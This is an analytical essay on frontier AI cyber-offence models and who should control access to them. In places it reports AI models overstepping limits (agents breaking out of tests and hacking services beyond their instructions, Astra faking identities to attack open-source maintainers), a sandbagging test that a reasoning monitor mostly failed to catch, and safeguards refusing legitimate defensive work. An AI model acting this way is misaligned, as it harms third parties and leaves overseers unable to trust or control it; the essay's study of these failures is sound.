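The NCSC admits that little of this advice is new, but it says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date and that open-weight models will likely have skills comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. A hospital that judged an old server an acceptable risk two years ago should therefore reassess that risk, even if the server hasn't changed.

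Much of the backlog results from earlier savings. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap", Richard Horne said when the NCSC published its annual review (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that governments are repeating the mistake by focusing on restricting models while neglecting patching and resilience. It contrasts the White House's restrictions on Mythos with its proposed $700 million cut to CISA.

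The contrast between restricting AI models and funding resilience is fair, but the two policies don't compete for much of the same money. Asking Anthropic to limit a release costs the government little, and dropping that limit wouldn't save enough to buy new servers for one hospital. Restrictions are more likely to draw ministers' attention away from resilience, or to give them an excuse to delay spending on it.

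### Repairs that take years

Lasting fixes are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart. The British government's strategy for securing its own systems runs from 2022 to 2030, and the government missed the strategy's goal of hardening critical functions by 2025. Replacing one old system can take several years because staff have to move the data, rebuild the connections to other systems and keep the service running throughout.

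Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most of the mistakes that let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory it shouldn't. Attackers have long exploited these mistakes, which are common in older languages such as C. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google reported that the share of Android's flaws caused by memory mistakes had fallen from 76 to 24 percent in six years.

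That is fast for such a large system, and Google didn't have to rewrite everything. But Google has far more programmers than the maker of the hospital's file-transfer program, and a memory-safe language wouldn't have prevented the hospital's flaw, which isn't a memory mistake.

Mathematical verification could prevent security flaws in software. Programmers state precisely what a program must do, such as never storing a file outside the uploads folder, and then prove that the code always does so. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, verifying the tens of millions of lines in Linux would be impractical.

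AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the cost of verifying software should fall a great deal. People will still have to decide what to prove, and a proof covers only the properties they specify. If nobody specified the rule about the uploads folder, a verified program could still break it.

Old weaknesses in encryption can last a long time. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both used AI agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

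Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys. This doesn't threaten the 2,048-bit keys that most websites with RSA use, which are vastly harder to break. US government standards ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, so organisations that still depend on them have had more than a decade to replace them. The remaining 1,024-bit keys are most likely to be in old devices that nobody has listed.

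Organisations face a larger change, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length. In 2025 the NCSC set a timetable for moving to methods that should resist such an attack. Organisations are supposed to find everything that needs changing by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

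## When is it right to build, withhold or release such a model?

Someone has to decide whether to build the next model before hospitals are ready for it, and who may use it once it exists. If nobody may use it, it can't help the maker of a hospital's file-transfer program find a flaw in that program, but if it is open to everyone, a criminal might find the flaw first.

### The case for building

Zhuo and colleagues base their proposal that defenders build offensive agents on three premises:

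1. Attackers will get such agents whatever responsible developers do, because they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model or train their own.
2. Defenders who have watched a capable agent attack copies of their systems can predict real attacks and repair the weak points sooner.
3. Developers can contain the agent while they learn from it.

If all three are true, refusing to build the agent weakens defenders without weakening attackers. Zhuo and colleagues propose that developers test every version of the agent and decide where it may run based on its measured skill. They concede that keeping such an agent away from malicious users would be a significant challenge.

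A critic can object that the builders help create the danger they offer to defend against. Leading companies are ahead of attackers, since the best open-weight models trail theirs by months. If developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders, a company that builds early for defence also helps attackers get the same ability sooner. The premise about rivals is therefore a better reason to keep pace with attackers than to race ahead of them.

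The usual reply is that one company's restraint would achieve little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, so someone else would probably have built such a model soon even if Anthropic never had. This is a good reply from one company acting alone, but it is much weaker when every leading company gives it, because together they could slow down.

It doesn't free a builder of responsibility either. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that everyone who helps cause a harmful outcome is by default fully responsible for it, even if no single contribution was wrong. They are reluctant to blame a toolmaker for harm it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Since July 2026, though, no leading developer can say it couldn't have foreseen agents escaping from a test. A company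 might be right to build the model and still owe the hospital help with the consequences, such as money for repairs.

### The case for withholding

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can never get them back. The harm could also be widespread, because thousands of organisations may run the same vulnerable program. When nobody knows how bad the harm would be, precaution favours withholding the parameters, because the developer can still release them later if withholding proves to be a mistake. This argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own computers, since the company can switch it off, although it can't recall any exploits that customers have already written.

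But waiting does harm too, because people without access stay exposed to flaws that others can find. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model. Relative to the barred firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

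However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because more flaws were published, so the study is good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but weak evidence that attackers did less damage. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

The firms left out of Glasswing did get some extra help from independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with companies that did. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code.

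Whether withholding is worthwhile depends partly on whom it delays. In the mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), each group without access eventually gets an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The higher this chance, the more the group would have gained from an immediate release.

With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for well-funded attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, the chance of still lacking such a model after one year is 39 percent for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. Withholding a model therefore hinders these defenders more than these attackers. But it hinders petty criminals most of all if they have no other way to get such a model, which is one of the best reasons to withhold it.

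Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to an open release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access does best when petty criminals would do a lot of damage and well-funded attackers are slow to find a substitute. Another policy, giving selected defenders the model first and everyone else later, helps only if those defenders protect their systems before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has an 11 percent chance of working.

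### The older dispute over publishing flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about a similar choice, whether to publish the flaws they find. According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" in 2001 and wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves. Others favoured full disclosure, which means publishing everything. Schneier later argued in *Debating Full Disclosure* that secrecy works only if attackers can't find a flaw themselves and companies will pay to fix flaws the public doesn't know about. He considered both assumptions false.

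*"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argued that companies act because of the threat of publication. The deadline in coordinated disclosure relies on this threat.

Schneier's two assumptions are also worth checking before a developer withholds a model, because attackers may get the same ability elsewhere and the people with access may not do the repairs. Even short periods of secrecy can now fail. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a five-day embargo that a researcher had agreed with the makers of Linux distributions. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready.

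But the old dispute was about one flaw at a time, whereas a model can find flaws in almost any program. Someone who finds a flaw like the one in the file-transfer program has only one maker to warn, and the flaw becomes less dangerous as users install the patch. A model's developer can't warn every maker in advance, and no patch will end the danger. For this reason, Happe and colleagues consider responsible disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure, practically infeasible for a general-purpose agent.

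There is no obvious deadline for releasing a model either. Ninety days may be a reasonable time to fix one program, but it isn't based on how long every hospital needs to prepare. Publishing a flaw pressures a company that can fix it, whereas releasing a model pressures everyone, including clinics with nobody to install a patch. Developers can still use coordinated disclosure for each flaw their models find, and Happe and colleagues say they must.

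### When any one developer can decide for everyone

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and all want what is best for the public. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases its model. With *N* developers and an error rate of *p*, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

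*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, so the risk grows with the number of developers even if none of them is greedy or careless.

Deciding jointly can reduce the risk, but a lot depends on the voting rule. If each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the results are:

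| Rule for five developers | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every developer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, so that the most anxious developer decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. If a release would have helped thousands of small software makers repair their programs, one overcautious veto leaves their customers exposed to attack.

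The table probably overstates the benefit of majority voting, because real developers' mistakes aren't independent. Developers run similar tests, read the same research and want to sell similar products. If all five always made the same mistakes, the error rate would be 10 percent under every rule, so voting wouldn't help. A joint body therefore needs members with different evidence and different interests, which a committee of AI companies wouldn't have.

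Developers can also correct for the curse without meeting. A developer that wants to release when nobody else does should ask whether it is the one that made the mistake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who allow for their own mistakes in this way largely avoid the problem. In the example, each developer would have to cut its error rate from 10 to about 2 percent to bring the joint risk down to 10 percent, which is a lot to expect of companies racing each other.

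*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who act alone better than their failures, and that the wider public might have voted for the leak.

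Who would vote on an AI model matters just as much. If only companies able to release one can vote, the vote excludes any company that stopped building because it thought the danger too great, as well as the hospitals that attackers might target. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't settle who should vote.

### Fairness and the right to decide

A hospital that has never used an AI model can still be attacked with one. Companies with early access get better protection, while the hospital has to wait. This arrangement is easier to justify if the early users protect others too, and many of them do. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every hospital that installs the update. But if the hospital's file-transfer program comes from a small company, that company is unlikely to get early access. Access would be fairer if it depended on how many people rely on a system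 and how little its owner can do without help. The small company might then come before a rich bank that can hire its own red team.

Fairness also concerns who takes part in the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* objects that groups working on AI accountability were left out, although the consequences reach well beyond computer security.

Someone can make a wise and fair decision without having the right to make it. A company normally needs nobody's permission to keep a product off the market, but here its choice affects how exposed millions of strangers are to cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* says the public was "relieved" rather than "protected" when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, because no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. An elected government has a better claim to decide for its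 own citizens, but not for people in other countries who use the same software.

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can't consult the whole world before acting, so it is justified in acting alone for a short time. Even the Stimson Center, which opposes restriction as a lasting policy, grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It worries more about the precedent, which less friendly companies could use to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. The longer a restriction lasts, the less urgency justifies acting alone, and the more the company owes outsiders its reasons and a way to challenge them.

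### Nuclear weapons and dangerous biology

Crespo puts Mythos in the same category as nuclear technology, as something people must control before they use it widely. The comparison is useful for security, since a stolen model, like a stolen warhead, could do great harm. But a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and trackable by inspectors. When staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it in the late 1970s, readers still couldn't build one without the material and a large industrial effort. A thief who copies a model needs only suitable computers to run it.

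A bomb also can't repair anything, so hospitals lose nothing by being denied bombs. Treating security tools like weapons does have drawbacks. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that also covers conventional weapons, added intrusion software to their control list. Happe and colleagues report that the rules hindered researchers who shared information about flaws across borders, and that the countries narrowed the rules after protests.

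Biology is a closer match, because the same research can help people make vaccines or weapons. It also offers a precedent for joint restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed among themselves to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. But there was hardly a biotechnology industry yet, so the scientists gave up far less money than AI companies would by pausing.

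Happe and colleagues note that setting up a biology laboratory costs a great deal, while using an existing AI model costs very little. That makes access rules harder to enforce for AI. But a software maker can sometimes write a patch in a day, and nobody can make a vaccine that fast. The case for withholding a method of making a dangerous virus is therefore stronger than the case for withholding a model that also helps to write patches.

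### Whom the public trusts

Several American polls from 2026 asked who should decide about AI safety, although none was specifically about cyber models. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49 percent of 1,690 adults want the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies, 16 percent want the companies to have it, and 35 percent are unsure. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones.

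Most Americans, however, doubt that the government would do the job well. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). People can think the government has the right to decide and still doubt its ability.

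*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, before Mythos Preview. Asked whom they would trust most to run advanced AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Those who did choose an institution favoured multinational and public-private partnerships. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. The polls are decent evidence that Americans don't want companies to decide alone, but they don't show what people in other countries want.

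### Four criteria for judging a controller

These arguments suggest four criteria for judging anyone who controls such a model, whether a company, a government or a new body. The criteria can conflict, since a body that answers to many people may decide too slowly in an emergency.

- Competence: The controller can test a model properly, knows how far to trust the results, and lets outsiders with different interests look for its mistakes.
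- Accountability: It has to give reasons to someone who can overrule it, and it pays for the harm that its mistakes cause.
- Fairness of access: It publishes its rules for choosing users, and those rules take account of who is exposed and who can't protect themselves, as well as who is rich or already a customer.
- Restraint in its own use: It doesn't use the model to spy on, attack or gain power over people who lack it, and outsiders can check this. A controller that denies the model to everyone else still has it.

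## Should the companies that build the models decide who uses them?

For now, they mostly do. Governments have stepped in a few times, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide from day to day who can use their strongest cyber models, under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI's procedure shows the usual steps:

1. The company sets a threshold for dangerous ability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels it describes.
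2. Staff and outside testers measure each new model against the threshold.
3. The company's leaders decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, but the leaders have the last word.
4. The company divides users into tiers and gives the public the most restricted version.
5. People who want a higher tier prove who they are and explain what they will use it for. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could do for other people's security.
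6. Automated monitors check what users ask for and what the model does.
7. If the company sees signs of abuse, it can tighten an account's limits, suspend the account or ban it.

If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards, but it can still sell the model once its leaders consider the safeguards sufficient.

### Anthropic's head start for defenders

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It offered the model to members of Project Glasswing instead. The 11 founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and 40 more organisations got access, according to Just Security.

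Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. This split favoured finding flaws over fixing them, although fixing them was the slower step. The free use probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it was giving away its own product.

Anthropic then wanted to admit another 70 organisations, a plan that the Trump administration reportedly opposed.

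On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic split its strongest model line into Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted groups. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview and had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A US export order soon interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Nine weeks was a short head start. Most of the open-source repairs had not been made when Fable 5 came out, so the public's protection depended much more on Fable 5's safeguards than on what Glasswing had fixed by then.

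In October Anthropic rebuilt its vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, around three tiers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Google, which has a similar scheme, offered its Gemini 4 Argon model first to vetted defenders, who can use it without the usual cyber restrictions.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's vetting scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now also called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers it has had since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model with fewer blocks, for work such as reviewing code and investigating intrusions. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically to find flaws, write exploits and run mock attacks.

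A user's tier greatly affects what they can get. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2 percent through Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 percent.

OpenAI announced these tiers on 10 August, while it was making a much harder decision about its next model, Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it had paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work with Astra except work that already met stricter security rules. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for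 future versions of the model.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model to the public. The highest danger rating in OpenAI's rules had delayed the release by weeks.

Some of the evidence for the rating comes from two experiments in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12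 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

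The definition of "Critical" refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and OpenAI's experts and Irregular seem to disagree about what counts as hardened. OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating, so it seems to have been cautious. But a company in a hurry could use the same vague wording to avoid a rating that would delay its product.

OpenAI released Astra to the public without its strongest cyber functions, which it at first gave only to a small group of testers. It has since widened access through Blue. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, to selected Red customers. By default, they can send requests through OpenAI's API only from approved networks.

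*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer the model to all Red customers within weeks.

### What the safeguards stop

If a criminal asks the public version of Astra to attack the hospital's file-transfer server, the model's training should make it refuse. If it starts to answer anyway, a classifier that reads its internal activity may pause the reply while another system checks whether the reply is harmful. Two other monitors scan the conversation. A fast one picks out anything related to cyber attacks, and a slower one, which can reason about the content, blocks whatever breaks the rules.

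OpenAI has also added a monitor to catch agents that exceed their instructions. It reads the agent's written reasoning and actions and can stop the task. But it runs alongside the agent, so the agent can do harm before the monitor reacts. For some requests sent through the programming interface, it can raise an alarm but can't pause the work.

Four private firms tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it has taken measures against them. The four firms knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, so their failure is more reassuring, though it doesn't show that a patient attacker would also fail.

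The safeguards also stop a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI asked Astra for the kind of exploit that researchers use to prove a flaw to a program's maker. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 92 percent through Blue. For mock attacks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. Defenders already faced high refusal rates from several companies' models before Astra came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported.

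OpenAI seems to have made more progress in stopping agents from attacking things they shouldn't. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test that gives an agent a very hard or impossible task, with other services nearby that are easy to hack. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hack those services in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI tested its specialised models, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond what it was allowed to do in 5.51 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 percent. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

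A rate of 0.07 percent is about one run in 1,400. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at this rate 20,000 agents would produce about 14 violations. OpenAI designed the test to tempt agents, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But it also built the test around a failure it already knew about, and agents may find other ways to misbehave. The security firm Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering results from independent testers. In their simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software.

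Another finding in the system card matters more for company control, because the procedure starts with a test of the model's abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this secretly. Astra did it only when told to, and there is no sign that it did so in its real safety tests. But a later model that hid its abilities could score below the threshold, and the company might never apply the safeguards meant for it.

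### A bank, a water utility and a lone researcher

These schemes resemble a strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders better AI tools than attackers have. The strategy has three levels. For low-risk abilities, a developer should "promote access" by spreading the model widely, for example by publishing its parameters or paying defenders' costs. For medium-risk abilities, it should "manage access" by checking who the users are and limiting what each can do. For the most dangerous abilities, it should "deny by default" and admit only a few selected defenders.

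The developer also has to judge each applicant. It asks how safely the applicant could handle the model, and how much other people depend on the applicant's security. Here is how the strategy might treat three very different users:

| User | Promote access | Manage access | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Uses the model freely | Gets broad access after checks, with monitoring | May be one of the few admitted |
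| Rural water utility | Gets free use and help with setting it up | Gets simple defensive tools, or help from a vetted security firm | Gets no access, but an approved operator tests its systems |
| Lone researcher | Uses the model freely | Gets access for stated work after an identity check | Gets no access, or works under supervision |

The bank is the easiest case, because it has a security team that can confine an agent and many customers who would suffer from a break-in. The water utility's customers depend on it just as much, but the utility may have nobody who could run an offensive agent safely. An agent pointed at a live pump controller could cause the damage it was supposed to prevent.

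So the organisations that most need help are often the least able to qualify for it. The obvious remedy is to let a more capable organisation use the model on their behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme in which security companies use the company's restricted models for their clients. But the utility couldn't ask just any firm with access, because OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars approved customers from extending their access to outsiders.

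OpenAI is also setting up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and it offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Credits would help the utility find its flaws, but someone would still have to provide cash for a technician to replace the pump controller.

Individuals are the hardest applicants to judge because a stranger with a good explanation may be a criminal and, unlike a bank, may have no known address, supervisors or reputation to lose. But independent researchers check obscure programs that large companies have no reason to examine, like the one at the hospital. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, who have to verify their identity and, since September, use a hardware security key. The key makes the account harder to steal but doesn't show what its owner intends. It therefore makes sense to give researchers enough access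 to prove that a flaw is real, and to ask for more evidence before allowing them to attack live systems.

### Why leave the decision to companies?

Companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be "Critical". A legislature would have needed months, and even a well-staffed regulator would first have had to obtain the evidence.

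The companies also know more than anyone else about their models. Their staff can read an agent's reasoning, compare versions of a model during training and see how thousands of customers use it. They can change the safeguards for everybody when someone finds a new jailbreak, and close the account of a customer who turns out to be a criminal. A government that wanted to do this itself would need its own engineers with access to the companies' systems.

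But knowledge only helps if the company acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed agents breaking the rules weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued. Withdrawal isn't always quick or complete, either. Just Security reported in the spring that at least one group had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, so vetting the members of Glasswing wasn't enough to control who used the model.

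Speed and knowledge are much weaker reasons for letting companies choose the threshold or decide when a restriction ends. Outsiders could make both decisions if companies shared their evidence.

### Are the warnings just marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" helps a company sell access to it, and limiting access to a small group of chosen customers makes the model look even more desirable.

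Independent tests refute the strongest version of this charge. Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Mozilla, which had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, rated the 81 Firefox flaws as severe and has released fixes for many of them. Irregular's results are somewhat weaker evidence because OpenAI published them in its own system card, but they include findings unfavorable to the company.

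The tests don't support every claim. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. According to Riley, Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI's claim looks like ordinary salesmanship about a dangerous product. A warning can be true and still help sales, so knowing the motive doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe it. But the motive is a good reason to want outside tests of every such claim, including claims that a model is safe.

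### Interests, criteria and appeals

Companies' commercial motives matter more when they decide who can use their models. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cyber security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Shao reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to sell more to businesses and has hired a chief revenue officer with a background in security software. OpenAI has released four specialised cyber models this year.

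OpenAI loses revenue whenever it rejects a customer, and a rival may accept that customer instead. If OpenAI admits someone who attacks a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to admit large customers a little too easily. It also has an incentive to refuse lone researchers too often, because they bring in almost no revenue and take time to check. OpenAI delayed Astra and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, so it would be unfair to conclude that the companies consider only money. But outsiders can't tell how much revenue influenced any particular decision.

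Published criteria would help. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners without publishing any. OpenAI names general factors, such as identity, risk and intended use, but these are too broad for a rejected applicant to know why it was turned down. The applicant can try Anthropic or Google, but has no obvious outside body to appeal to.

The thresholds have a similar weakness. OpenAI writes the definition of "Critical", runs most of the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The definition is a voluntary commitment, so OpenAI could change it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for laws requiring outside testing, so at least one leading company doesn't want to rely on voluntary rules alone.

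The companies also keep the strongest tools for themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber to customers, OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. OpenAI says it is working with the open-source community to disclose and repair them, which is the right thing to do. But until the patches are out, a private company knows how to take over many other people's computers, and the public mostly has to trust that it uses this knowledge only for repair.

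## How long can restricted access hold?

Vetting and monitoring protect a hospital only as long as attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted groups. By November, anyone could download a Chinese model that attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5 does.

### How a capability spreads

Another company can develop the same ability independently, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Chinese developers have also been improving their models quickly without building new ones from scratch. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training takes a model that has learned from vast amounts of text and trains it further to be a useful assistant or agent. Keeping Mythos Preview away from the public does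 little to slow this work.

A developer can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. ARI's *After Mythos*, an American policy analysis, lists this among the ways abilities spread beyond any single developer's control. Two Chinese companies have been accused of distilling American models, though the accusations don't prove that they did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Beijing company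 Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's model.

Restricted access helps more against distillation than against independent development, because a rival needs a model's answers to distill it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did badly on cyber tests. That would make sense if Kimi K3 had learned from a model whose safeguards blocked the most useful answers about attacks.

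Theft is the fastest way around restricted access, since a thief who copies a model's parameters gets all its capabilities at once. In 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a model that size requires a cluster of expensive chips, so theft is more useful to a state than to a petty criminal.

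Attackers can also get more out of a weaker model by improving its harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, divides work among several copies and checks the results. Once any developer publishes a model's parameters, that model is permanently available to everyone.

### How far behind the open models are

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, it was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI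 has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 came out before the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, gave a first indication. The figures below come mostly from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The closed models' average ExploitBench score comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

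| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
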